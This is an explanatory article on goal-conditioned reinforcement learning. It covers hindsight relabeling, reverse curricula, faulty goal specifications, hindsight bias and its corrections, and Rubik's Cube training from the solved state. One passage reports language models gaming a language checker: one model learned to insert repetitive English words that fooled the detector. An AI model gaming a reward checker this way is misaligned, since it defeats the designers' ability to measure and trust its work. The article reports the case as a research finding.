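# Training signals built backward from a goal state, and what happens when the goal is ambiguous

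## How a specified goal becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. A designer supplies a numerical signal of success, called the reward, and the program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Many tasks have an obvious end point, such as a solved puzzle, a key in a lock or a cup on a shelf. For these, the designer can describe the end state and let the training procedure find a way to reach it. Several methods work backward from the end state to estimate how much earlier states and actions are worth. This saves the designer a good deal of effort, but it makes the description of the end state very important, because every value the program learns derives from it.

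### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, such as the arrangement of a puzzle, or the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of nearby objects. The program, or agent, picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a). A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

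The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times. A value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s. A close relative, Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s. Under the best possible policy the values satisfy Bellman's equation:

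V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward from its best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to.

The equation defines V in terms of itself, so it does not yield the answer directly. A program can, however, use it as an instruction. It begins with any guess V₀ and overwrites each state's value with the right-hand side, computed from the current guess:

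Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ]

Each overwriting is called a backup. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) explains that a sweep of backups over all states multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, so repeated sweeps converge on the true values when γ is below 1. An agent that does not know the probabilities cannot compute the sum, but it can use the next state it observes to move V(s) a small step toward r + γV(s′). This is called temporal-difference learning. Large problems also require a neural network instead of a table of values, and convergence is then no longer guaranteed.

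Murphy illustrates the effect of the discount with a corridor of five cells. The agent moves up or down, the episode ends at either end of the corridor, and only entering the bottom cell gives a reward, which is 1. With γ = 0.9, the cell next to the goal has a value of 1, and the next two have values of 0.9 and 0.81. If all values start at zero, the first sweep of backups gives value only to the cell beside the goal, and each later sweep reaches one cell farther. An agent that follows the rising values takes the shortest path to the goal. With γ = 0, only the cell beside the goal ever acquires value. With γ = 1, all three inner cells have a value of 1, so an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer down to up.

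The designer's goal enters this calculation only through the reward function R. If R gives the reward at the wrong cell, the same sweeps converge at the same rate, but the resulting values lead the agent to that cell.

### Why a reward at the goal alone teaches so little

The simplest way to turn a goal into a reward is to give 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* that if the episode ends at the goal and there is no discount, the expected return from a starting state is exactly the probability of reaching the goal in the time allowed. The designer also does not need to know how to perform the task.

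The drawback is that the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that all failed attempts have the same total reward, so the learner can't tell a near miss from an attempt that came nowhere close. It has nothing to learn from until its first success, which a beginner acting at random may never reach.

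Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrated the problem with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. A row of 40 bits has about 1.1 trillion arrangements. They argued that for rows longer than this, standard algorithms would never receive any reward other than −1, and that better exploration would not help because the space is too large to search. In their experiment, a standard deep Q-network, which learns Q with a neural network, could not get beyond 13 bits. The Rubik's Cube has far more configurations, about 4.3 × 10¹⁹, and McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, gave a positive reward at only one of them.

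A decade of better algorithms and faster simulators has not solved the problem. In *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on simulated mazes, a four-legged robot climbing a box and an arm moving a ring between pegs. With reward only at the goal and no further help, PPO succeeded in a few runs of the simplest maze and never on any other task.

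Designers can add rewards for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping, but these rewards can teach the wrong behavior. Florensa and colleagues describe an arm that must slide a ring down over a peg. If the reward depends on the distance from the ring to the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to set the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top. One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The designer still has to choose a useful Φ. The methods below don't require one, because they keep the plain reward at the goal and change the experience from which the agent learns.

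### Four ways to work backward

One way to turn a goal into a training signal is to generate training states by working outward from the goal. Autodidactic iteration, the method of McAleer and colleagues, does this by making random moves from a solved Rubik's Cube. Some of the resulting states are one move from the reward, so backups can pick up reward from the start of training, and value can then spread to more thoroughly scrambled cubes.

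Another way to get a training signal from a goal is hindsight relabeling, which turns every failed attempt into a positive example by relabeling it with the outcome it reached. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the learner can store it as a successful attempt at that other goal.

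A learner can also estimate values for many goals together. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, proposed an algorithm for goals that change over time. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single goal-conditioned function, V(s, g), which takes a state and a goal as input and generalises to goals not seen in training. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, explain that, with a suitable reward, the value of such a function is the discounted probability of being at the goal in the future. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, use every step of experience to update the values of all goals, just as someone who passes the dentist on the way to the supermarket also learns a route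 to the dentist. On a video-game benchmark with 512 goals, updating all of them slowed training by only 34 percent compared with updating one.

The last way to turn a goal into a training signal is a reverse curriculum, which Florensa and colleagues introduced. The agent first practises from states near the goal, where even clumsy behaviour sometimes succeeds, and starts farther away as it improves. Pfammatter and colleagues also expand the practice goals outward from the usual start, while the starting states expand outward from the goal.

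### Goals as sets of states

All four approaches need a test of success. Andrychowicz and colleagues write it as a function that returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for the rest. In robot benchmarks, the test is often a list of conditions. For example, *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) uses conditions such as On(bowl, plate), which is true when the bowl rests on the plate. A run succeeds when every condition holds before time runs out.

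The stated goal is the set of end states that the training procedure counts as success, while the intended goal is the set that the designer would accept on reflection. Reflection is needed because designers rarely write out the intended goal in full. They discover much of it when they see an end state that the procedure counts as success and realize that it is unacceptable.

Relabeling also requires the program to work out which goal a failed attempt reached, so that it can store the attempt as a success at that goal. It does this with an achieved-goal map, a function that takes a state and returns a goal that the state satisfies. In the robot-arm tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the map returns the object's position, and a goal counts as reached when the object lies within a fixed tolerance of the target. Pfammatter and colleagues use the position of the robot's body or of the ring.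 These maps ignore orientation, speed and the rest of the scene, so two states with the same position count as the same achievement. The choice of map therefore determines which differences between outcomes can matter to the goal.

The map from states to goals also fits some goals badly. Matthews and colleagues observe that the usual form of hindsight relabeling assumes each state achieves exactly one goal. But many different states would satisfy a request such as washing the dishes, and a single state may satisfy several requests at once.

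### Five faults in a goal

Suppose someone wants a household robot to put a cup on a shelf, and writes a test that counts a run as successful when the centre of the cup is within five centimetres of a chosen point just above the shelf. The test is short and easy to compute, but it can go wrong in five ways.

A success test may accept states that the designer would reject, such as a cup lying on its side or one that the robot is still holding in place. These false goals are particularly harmful when they are easier to reach than the intended goal. Suppose standing the cup upright takes ten moves and tipping it onto the board takes four. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on success, the upright route has a starting value of about 0.39 and the tipping route about 0.73. Backups therefore favour tipping, which is correct under the test but overestimates tipping's value for the intended goal. *The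 Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) derives a similar result for rewards from vision-language models, which grade behaviour from images and text: rewarding behaviour that does not satisfy the instruction implies an estimate above the true optimal value.

The test may also reject states that the designer would accept, and each such state is a missed goal. For example, a cup that stands upright eight centimetres to the left is well placed but earns no reward. Missed goals make success rarer, which can prevent learning entirely in a task with sparse reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme case with language models, in which a checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Performance rose after a long delay, once one model, Qwen, had learned to answer in Chinese and another, OLMo, had learned to insert repetitive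 English words that fooled the language detector. If a checker instead rejects every answer in some subject area, performance there can at best plateau.

False goals appear to be the more harmful error, at least in one setting. In experiments with language models that reward their own answers, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that wrongly granted rewards harmed learning much more than wrongly withheld ones when the total amount of error was the same. Neither of these language-model experiments used backward training, so they apply to backward methods only by analogy.

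A different fault arises when the specification fits several goals. For example, the designer might supply a photograph instead of a written test, showing a blue cup at the left end of the upper shelf, beside a teapot. The designer might want any cup on that shelf, this cup in exactly this spot, or the cup next to the teapot wherever the teapot is. A backup needs a definite reward for every state, so the training procedure has to adopt one reading, even if nobody chose it. Ordinary value learning has no step for asking which reading was meant, as a person probably would. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for robot decision-making, includes a response mode in which the robot asks the user a clarifying question.

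Sometimes no state can meet the goal. For example, the cup may have to stand upright between two boards that are closer together than the cup is tall. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the true value of every state is then 0. If the reward is −1 per step and the episode never ends, the value is −1/(1 − γ) everywhere, or −10 when γ = 0.9. Either way, the values give no reason to prefer one action to another. A program can catch some impossible goals in advance. *RoboPlayground* (2026) checks the logic of a task before simulating it and flags circular requirements, such as block A supporting B, B supporting C and C supporting A. A check on support relations would not detect that a cup is too tall. Other goals become impossible along the way. In one of the simulated tasks of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, a robot must push a box out of its path, and a push in the wrong direction makes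 the goal unreachable.

Finally, the goal may not account for damage done along the way. The robot puts the cup upright in the right place but knocks a glass off the counter while doing it. Pfammatter and colleagues reward their robot for standing on the box, "not for how it gets there", and present this omission as a convenience. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a hazard, because a robot can pass a task's final test and still leave a person, an appliance or an object in danger. Discounting makes the problem worse because a detour around the glass takes more moves and so earns less reward.

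Some of this damage produces a false goal, an end state that passes the test but that the designer would reject. If broken glass is still on the floor at the end, a longer test could exclude that state. But if the arm swung past a child's face and missed, the end state may hold no trace of it, and no set of end states can rule it out unless the state includes a record of what happened. Without that record, the designer needs a separate condition on the route. *IS-Bench* (2025), a test of household agents, passes a plan only if its final state meets the task goal and the plan also meets safety conditions that apply at particular moments along the way.

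### Hiding and exposing an error

Training leaves a record, which typically includes rewards, success rates and value estimates, and sometimes the states the agent visited. A method exposes a wrong goal if something in this record differs from what an otherwise identical run with the right goal would have produced. If nothing differs, the method hides the error. Someone may still discover the error by walking into the kitchen and finding the cup on its side, but that doesn't count as the method exposing it.

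A false goal is hard to detect from the training record, because the success rate climbs, the agent receives rewards and the values settle just as they would if the agent had mastered a correct test. An impossible goal is easier to notice because the success rate stays at zero. But the rate also stays at zero when the goal is good and the agent has not managed to reach it, so a zero success rate is not enough to identify the goal as the problem.

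Ordinary variation between runs makes the comparison even harder. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with the same environment, network, learning rule and distribution of goals, changing only the random seed. Under one temporal-difference method, the average success rate ranged from 0.26 to 0.67. A fall in success of that size is therefore weak evidence of a faulty goal. The average also could not explain why particular goals failed, so the paper traced where the learned policy led from every starting cell.

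The designer's choice of what to record affects which outcomes can be told apart. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks success against the simulator's states and events, warns that a good-looking final image, a completed command and the agent's own claim of success can each be insufficient. Training logs can be insufficient in the same way. If the log of the cup task contains only the cup's position, which is the output of the achieved-goal map, an upright cup and a tipped one can leave identical entries. A log of the full state also includes the cup's orientation, so anyone who checks it can tell the two apart.

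## What theory shows about values worked out backward from a goal

When each move has only one possible outcome, a short derivation shows exactly how a false goal changes every learned value. When outcomes are random, hindsight relabeling can also produce wrong estimates of how likely an action is to succeed, even when the goal is correct.

### How a false goal spreads

Suppose that the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first arrives at any state in the stated goal, and that the attempt then ends. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, define the value of a state under this arrangement as the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until arrival. An agent that never arrives gets 0. Without randomness the best policy takes the shortest route every time, so the value of a state is γ^d, where d is its distance from the goal in steps. (A goal state itself has value 1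 here, so the cell beside it has value γ. In Murphy's corridor the cell beside the goal had value 1. The difference is one factor of γ throughout and leaves the order of the states unchanged.)

Now let the stated goal contain a set I of states that the designer wants and a set F of false goals. The distance to the stated goal is the distance to whichever set is nearer:

d(s, I ∪ F) = min[ d(s, I), d(s, F) ]

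Because γ is below 1, a shorter distance means a higher value, and the minimum over distances becomes a maximum over values:

V(s) = max[ γ^d(s, I), γ^d(s, F) ]

The learned value is therefore the value of reaching an intended goal or the value of reaching a false one, whichever is larger. The result contains no record of which one it was.

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The designer wants the agent to reach cell 10, but the test also accepts cell 2. From cell 5, cell 2 is three steps away and worth 0.9³ = 0.729, while cell 10 is five steps away and worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so the agent turns toward cell 2.

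| Starting cell | Value under the faulty test | Value if only cell 10 counted | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.387 | cell 2 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.478 | cell 2 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.590 | cell 2 |
| 6 | 0.656 | 0.656 | either |
| 7 | 0.729 | 0.729 | cell 10 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | cell 10 |

From cells to the left of cell 6, the agent always ends at the false goal. To the right of cell 6, the values are exactly what a correct test would have given, so a designer who tried the finished agent only from cells 7, 8 and 9 would find nothing wrong. Changing the discount factor doesn't help. With γ = 0.99, the two routes from cell 5 are worth 0.970 and 0.951, which are closer together but still in the same order, and with γ = 1 they tie.

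The backup equation still holds exactly in every cell. For example, the value of cell 5 should be 0.9 times that of its higher-valued neighbour. Cell 4 has value 0.810 and cell 6 has 0.656, so cell 5 should be 0.9 × 0.810 = 0.729, which it is. Engineers often monitor the mismatch between the two sides of the equation during training, and here it shrinks to zero, just as it would with a correct goal.

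Someone who knows the corridor can tell from the values that the agent is counting something nearer than cell 10 as success. A value of 0.729 corresponds to a distance of three steps, but cell 10 is five steps from cell 5. This check requires an independent estimate of the true distance, which is easy to get for eleven cells. The designer rarely has such an estimate for a robot arm in a kitchen, which is partly why the designer uses a learning method.

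Methods that spread value faster also spread it faster from a false goal. Chowdhury and colleagues study "divide and conquer" learning, which estimates the value of a long route by multiplying the values of two shorter ones that meet at a state in between. Ordinary backups need 64 rounds to carry value to a state 64 steps from the goal. Joining routes end to end doubles the reach each round, so it needs only six.

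When an action's outcome is random, the learned value can exceed both of the numbers in the formula. For example, an action might land on the intended goal half the time and on a false goal the other half. If only one of those goals counted as success, the action would be worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The faulty test accepts both, so the action is worth 0.90.

A missed goal makes the learned values too low rather than too high. Suppose the designer would be happy with either cell 2 or cell 10, but the test accepts only cell 10. The correct value at cell 5 is now 0.729, and the learned value is 0.590. The agent walks five steps from there when three would have been enough, and if it starts in cell 2, it leaves an acceptable state to reach cell 10. It still ends in an acceptable state. The error at cell 5 is 0.139, the same size as before, but the missed goal only adds two steps, while the false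 goal makes the agent fail the task. This comparison no longer holds if the test omits every acceptable state the agent can reach, because all the values are then zero, as they are for an impossible goal.

Hindsight relabeling can increase the number of false successes. *GCHR* (2025) writes the achieved-goal map as φ and takes each new goal from a later state in the same attempt, which guarantees that the relabeled steps lead to a reward. Suppose that cells 2 and 10 are blue, the others are grey, and φ returns only a cell's colour. If an attempt reaches cell 2, the program stores it as a success at "blue". It scores the attempt with the same φ that supplied the label, so the score always matches the label. These records are accurate about blue cells but don't show which blue cell the designer meant.

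### When relabeling misjudges the odds

The corridor example had a wrong goal and no randomness. When the goal is correct but the results of actions depend partly on luck, relabeling produces hindsight bias, meaning that it overestimates the value of actions that reached a goal by chance. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to exaggerate how predictable it was.

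Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that the bias can arise in an extended version of any finite environment. They take an environment with S states and add one action, which sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random and freezes it there permanently. The true chance of landing on any given goal is 1/S. If learning with relabeling reaches values where further updates cancel out on average, those values overestimate the freeze action for every goal and from every unfrozen state. The theorem assumes that values are stored in a table and that exploration visits every state and tries every action.

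The proof starts with the frozen states, whose values the learner gets right because nothing further can happen there. The value of the jump then depends only on the fraction of replayed jumps toward a goal that landed on that goal. This fraction is 1/S among replays that keep their original goal. It is 1 among relabeled replays, because a frozen agent has reached only the place where it landed, and relabeling makes that place the goal. Any mixture of the two exceeds 1/S.

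Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derived the size of the distortion for any environment. Let s′ be the state that follows an action and g the goal that the program assigns afterward. Among replays that carry the label g, the outcome s′ appears with this frequency:

apparent probability of s′ = true probability of s′ × (chance of choosing g after s′) / (chance of choosing g after the action)

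By Bayes' rule, outcomes that make g a likely label appear too often in the replays for g, and outcomes that lead elsewhere appear too rarely. Schramm and colleagues call this effect a survivorship bias. If a random accident stops an attempt short of g, the attempt receives some other label, so the accident disappears from the evidence about g. Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a walk beside a cliff, where random noise can push the agent sideways. Falls receive new labels, so the learner underestimates how often they happen and takes a shorter path too close to the edge.

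Schroecker and Isbell also explain why many other ways of altering the training data don't cause this harm. A program may replay some states or goals more often than others, and the backup for each case still has the right average. Choosing the goal after seeing the outcome causes harm because it makes the replayed environment seem more likely than the real one to produce the agent's goal.

The other theorem of Blier and Ollivier follows from the same observation. Relabeling is unbiased if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach any goal from any state. The state and action then determine the next state, so a goal chosen with knowledge of the outcome adds no information about it. Relabeling changes how often each combination of state, action and goal is replayed, and so how heavily its error counts, but the learning target for each combination stays correct. Because every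 goal is reachable and exploration can try every action, every combination comes up at least sometimes. If the number of states is finite, the true values are then the only fixed point.

This explains how a method with a known bias could do well on simulated robot arms, whose physics is usually deterministic. It also limits what we can conclude from that success about a workshop with slippery objects and worn motors.

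### A gamble that looks better than a skill

A one-step example shows how the bias can reverse a decision. There are ten possible goals, and the program relabels 80% of its replays, the share that Blier and Ollivier used in their tests. The agent chooses between two actions.

The gamble lands on one of the ten goals at random, so its true chance of reaching any particular goal is 10%. The agent has tried it equally often for all ten. The steady action is a practised move toward one particular goal, which it reaches 40% of the time, and its failures end up somewhere else. The agent has tried this action only when pursuing that goal.

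In 1,000 replays of the gamble, the program keeps the original goal in 200. That gives 20 replays per goal, 2 of them successes. The program relabels the other 800 with the goal the gamble happened to hit, which adds 80 replays per goal, all successes. Each goal then has 82 successes in 100 replays, so the learned value is 0.82.

In 100 replays of the steady action, the program keeps the original goal in 20, of which 8 succeed and 12 fail. It relabels the other 80. Of these, 32 had reached the goal, so their label stays the same. The other 48 had ended elsewhere, so they get different labels and no longer count as evidence about this goal. That leaves 8 + 32 = 40 successes in 20 + 32 = 52 replays, a success rate of 0.77.

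| | Gamble | Steady action |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Successes among replays for the goal | 82 of 100 | 40 of 52 |
| Learned value | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The learner picks the gamble and succeeds one time in ten instead of four times in ten. Both estimates are too high because the evidence leaves out 80% of each action's failures. The gamble benefits more because its failures are also counted as successes for other goals. Of its 82 successes at any one goal, 72 come from attempts at the other nine goals that reached this one by luck. The steady action gains no extra successes this way because the agent never tried it for another goal.

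The result depends on the share of replays that are relabeled. With a share of α, the gamble's learned value is α + 0.1(1 − α) and the steady action's is 0.4/(1 − 0.6α), so the gamble's is higher when α is above 5/9 (about 56%) but below 1. If the program relabeled every replay, both actions would have a learned value of 1 and the learner could not tell them apart. The result also depends on which actions the agent tried for which goals. Had it tried the steady action equally often for all ten goals, the many lucky arrivals at this one would have raised that action's learned value to about 0.96, and the learner would have made the right choice because of an inflated value.

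Longer tasks show the same reversal. Blier and Ollivier put an agent on a four-dimensional torus, a space that wraps around at its edges, and gave it the freeze action. The relabeling learner failed, while goal-conditioned learning without relabeling succeeded. Schramm and colleagues repeated the test and found that the relabeling learner always chose to freeze. They also built a grid with two routes to the goal, a short one past a hazard that stopped the robot 75% of the time and a longer, risk-free one. Ordinary Q-learning took the long route, while the relabeling learner took the short one and reached the goal less often. In a driving simulation, the relabeling learner learned to run a red light.

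Luck can also enter the values without relabeling. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that divide-and-conquer learning, which treats every recorded step as one the agent can repeat at will, converges to the value of the luckiest possible route. In their example, one action leads with equal probability to a state one step from the goal or to the start of a ten-step corridor. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 0.938, equivalent to a distance of 6.4 steps, but the method gives 0.980, equivalent to two steps. More data does not close the gap, because the wrong value is the method's fixed point.

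### Corrections and what they assume

In an early attempt at a correction, *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) diagnosed the problem differently. They argued that an agent really pursuing the new goal would probably have chosen a different action from the recorded one, so the replay exaggerates how probable that action was. They therefore made rewards in relabeled replays larger than real ones, to move the policy toward the actions in those replays. In simulations of an arm reaching for a target and a robotic finger flicking a spinner, larger hindsight rewards made learning faster than plain relabeling, though plain relabeling sometimes caught up later. Smaller hindsight rewards made learning slower.

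These results measure how fast agents learn in physics simulations without the random accidents that cause hindsight bias. The diagnosis also better fits a different problem, the bias that comes from learning from another policy's actions, which Wu and Chen (2023) separate from hindsight bias in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. A one-step backup estimates what follows from the recorded action, and in a deterministic environment it can do so correctly even if the current policy would never take that action. The mismatch between the policies starts to distort the values when a backup adds up rewards over several recorded steps. On the one-step gamble, ARCHER's remedy would make hindsight bias worse. If relabeled successes earn 2 and real ones earn 1, the gamble's learned value rises to 1.62 and the steady action's to 1.38, so the gap between them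 grows from 0.05 to 0.24.

USHER, Schramm and colleagues' method, keeps the relabeled replays but gives each one a weight that cancels the distortion. The weight is the true probability of the outcome divided by its apparent probability among the replays. For the gamble, a success gets a weight of 0.10/0.82, or about 0.12, and a failure gets 0.90/0.18, or 5. The 82 successes then count as 10 and the 18 failures as 90, which restores the correct value of 0.10. The same calculation corrects the steady action's value to 0.40.

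The calculation needs some failures to weight, so USHER mixes in goals drawn independently of what happened. The calculation also needs the probabilities, which aren't given, so USHER trains a network to predict which goals the agent will go on to reach. The derivation assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the state omits something, such as a wind that stays constant for a whole attempt, the guarantee no longer holds.

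Large weights make learning erratic, so Schramm and colleagues limit them to a range from 1/(1 + c) to 1 + c. They report the best performance with c near 0.3 and negligible remaining bias in most environments once c exceeds 1. The gamble is a harder case than most. With c = 1, a success there would get a weight of at least 0.5 and a failure a weight of at most 2. The learner would then value the gamble at 0.53 and the steady action at 0.46, so it would still wrongly choose the gamble.

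In simulation, USHER waited at the red light and avoided the freeze action. A simulated robot that threw a ball in uncertain wind succeeded 75% of the time with USHER, against 55% with plain relabeling. On deterministic robot-arm tasks the two methods performed about equally, as the theorem for deterministic environments predicts. Schramm and colleagues also tested a physical wheeled robot on a course with a fast but unreliable route. When an obstacle blocked that route, the robot reached 6 of 10 goals when trained with USHER and 4 of 10 when trained with plain relabeling. A difference of two goals in ten trials is weak evidence. In simulation the rates had been close to 100% and about 50%, and the physical robot replayed action sequences worked out there.

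Chowdhury and colleagues use a similar weight, but compute it from the learner's existing value estimates. It is the average value of the action's possible outcomes divided by the value of its actual outcome. This avoids the need for a separate network, but any error in the value estimates affects the weight. On simulated mazes with random teleporters, their full method averaged a success rate of 42.2%, against 32.5% for the divide-and-conquer method it extends. The weighting helped on these random tasks, but most of the gain came from other changes. One was to train on goals from the whole dataset as well as goals from the same attempt. Removing the goals from the whole dataset lowered the success rate by up to 20 percentage points on the random tasks.

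Schroecker and Isbell's value density estimation avoids the distortion by estimating how often each goal follows from an action. Plain relabeling instead estimates how often an action succeeds given a goal, and the choice of goal biases that estimate. A hundred gambles reach each of the ten goals about ten times, so each goal gets 0.10. The estimates must sum to 1 over all goals, so a lucky arrival at one goal lowers the estimates for the other nine.

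The approach works when the reward is positive at the goal and zero elsewhere. The value of an action for a goal is then proportional to the discounted probability of being at the goal later. Schroecker and Isbell point out that no method can get unbiased values for general rewards from relabeled replays alone, because a learner that never sees a failure can't estimate how bad failure is. Even with the goal-only reward, estimates of distant outcomes vary a great deal. Schroecker and Isbell therefore limit how far ahead they estimate the density, combine that estimate with ordinary backups, and use the larger of the two estimates. Taking the larger one assumes that both tend to be too low.

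In tests on simulated arms that push or slide an object, the density method performed about as well as relabeling when there was no noise. With noise that grew with the force of the movement, the relabeling learner improved quickly at first but settled at a lower success rate, behaving as though the noise could only help. The density method learned to allow for the risk.

Blier and Ollivier's own correction removes the need to observe a reward. In a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of coming within a distance ε of a target shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. They enlarge the reward as the target shrinks and take the limit in which the target is a single point. The average contribution of the reward then has an exact formula, which the program can apply without waiting to hit the target. At every state it visits, the program raises the value for the goal that this state achieves. It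 then draws a second goal independently of the outcome, which avoids hindsight bias, and performs an ordinary backup for that goal without a reward term.

The values this method would settle on are unbiased, but learning is unstable and may never reach them. The values must be very high close to the goal and very low everywhere else, and a neural network has trouble representing both accurately. The method learned the torus with the freeze action, where relabeling failed, and a six-dimensional torus on which ordinary goal-conditioned learning failed. But it did not learn at all on a simulated pushing task that plain relabeling solves easily, and on the torus it failed above about 15 dimensions.

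### Relabeling as a guess about the task

All these methods assume that a failed attempt should be labelled with the goal it reached. In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) ask for which task an attempt would have been a good one. This is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to infer what reward it was probably pursuing.

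Write ψ for a task, τ for an attempt and R_ψ(τ) for the total reward that the attempt earns under the task. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best way to relabel is to draw the task with this probability:

p(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp[ R_ψ(τ) ] / Z(ψ)

Here p(ψ) is how common the task is to begin with, and Z(ψ) is the sum of exp[R_ψ] over all possible attempts, weighted by each attempt's likelihood under the environment's random moves. Z is large for a task on which reward is easy to get. Dividing by it prevents every attempt from being assigned to the easiest task or the one with the largest reward scale. In a running simulation, adding a constant bonus to one task's reward caused a version without Z to assign too many attempts to that task and perform badly, while the version with Z was unaffected.

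Ordinary relabeling is the special case in which the reward is minus infinity if the attempt ends anywhere except at the goal, and 0 otherwise. Every task except "reach the final state" then has probability zero, so the formula returns the final state as the label. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that this reward is rarely the measure of success people care about. With other rewards, one attempt can suit several tasks. In a small grid where two recorded paths cross, their method identified the start of one path as also being a good start toward the end of the other. Q-learning on the enlarged data reached every goal, but with final-state relabeling it failed to reach some. On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, their method learned at least as fast as the alternatives.

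When an attempt satisfies several equally common readings of a goal, the formula gives the most probability to the reading least likely to be satisfied by accident. In the example of the cup that should go on a shelf, an attempt that leaves the blue cup beside the teapot satisfies both "any cup on the shelf" and "this cup beside the teapot". Suppose that both tasks are equally common, and that one random attempt in five would satisfy the broad task while one in fifty would satisfy the narrow one. Dividing by Z gives relative weights of 5 and 50, so the narrow task gets a probability of 91%. Both readings keep some probability, whereas an ordinary backup uses only one.

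This is still a guess about which task the attempt fits, and it doesn't take into account what the designer wanted. The method considers only the tasks the designer wrote down, so if the intended task is missing, it will confidently choose among the others. If a task's test accepts a false goal, an attempt that ends there fits the task as well as one that ends correctly. The formula also doesn't remove hindsight bias, because relabeling with the final state satisfies it and is biased when outcomes are random.

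### Wrong odds and wrong goals

The corridor and the gamble each isolate one error. In the corridor, every move is deterministic, and the agent can walk from any cell to any other if attempts don't end at the goal. By Blier and Ollivier's theorem, relabeling therefore gives unbiased values for whatever the test rewards. If the test wrongly accepts cell 2, the agent still learns to go there. The gamble has ten correct goals, but the learner fails because it misestimates the odds of reaching them.

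Correcting for hindsight bias makes a learner's estimates of its odds of reaching the stated goal more accurate, but it can't correct the goal itself. Suppose that one way of placing a cup passes the goal test in 40 of 100 attempts, but in 30 of those the cup is lying on its side. Another way passes in only 30, with the cup upright every time. The more accurate the learner's estimates are, the more reliably it chooses the first way. With perfect correction, it estimates 0.40 and 0.30, chooses the first, and leaves the cup upright in only 10 of 100 attempts.

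The error in the gamble is also easier for a designer to find than the error in the corridor. Schramm and colleagues measured bias by comparing the value the learner predicted at the start of an attempt with the reward it then collected. The gamble would fail this check, with a prediction of 0.82 and an average reward of 0.10. The check would miss the corridor error, because a learner starting from cell 5 predicts 0.729, walks to cell 2 and collects exactly that.

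## Puzzle solvers trained from the solved state

The Rubik's Cube has none of the randomness that causes hindsight bias. Each turn has one possible result, another turn undoes it, and special-purpose programs can find the shortest solution for comparison. If a cube solver's values are wrong, the error therefore comes from the training procedure, the neural network or the goal.

### Autodidactic iteration, step by step

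McAleer and colleagues trained a network that takes a cube as input and produces a value for it, along with a probability for each of the 12 possible moves. A move turns one of the six faces by 90 degrees in either direction. The reward is 1 for a move that solves the cube and −1 for any other move, with no discount. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program starts from a solved cube and makes a series of random moves, keeping the cube that results from each one. It does this many times.
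2. For each cube x that it kept, it tries all 12 moves and uses the current network to estimate the value of each resulting cube x′.
3. It sets the target value of x to the best sum of reward and estimated value, y(x) = maxₐ [ R(x′) + v(x′) ]. The move with the best sum becomes the target for the move probabilities.
4. It adjusts the network toward these targets. Each cube has a weight of 1/D(x), where D(x) is the number of scrambling moves that produced it, so a cube ten moves into a scramble counts a tenth as much as a cube after the first move.

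The network saw about 8 billion cubes in 44 hours of training.

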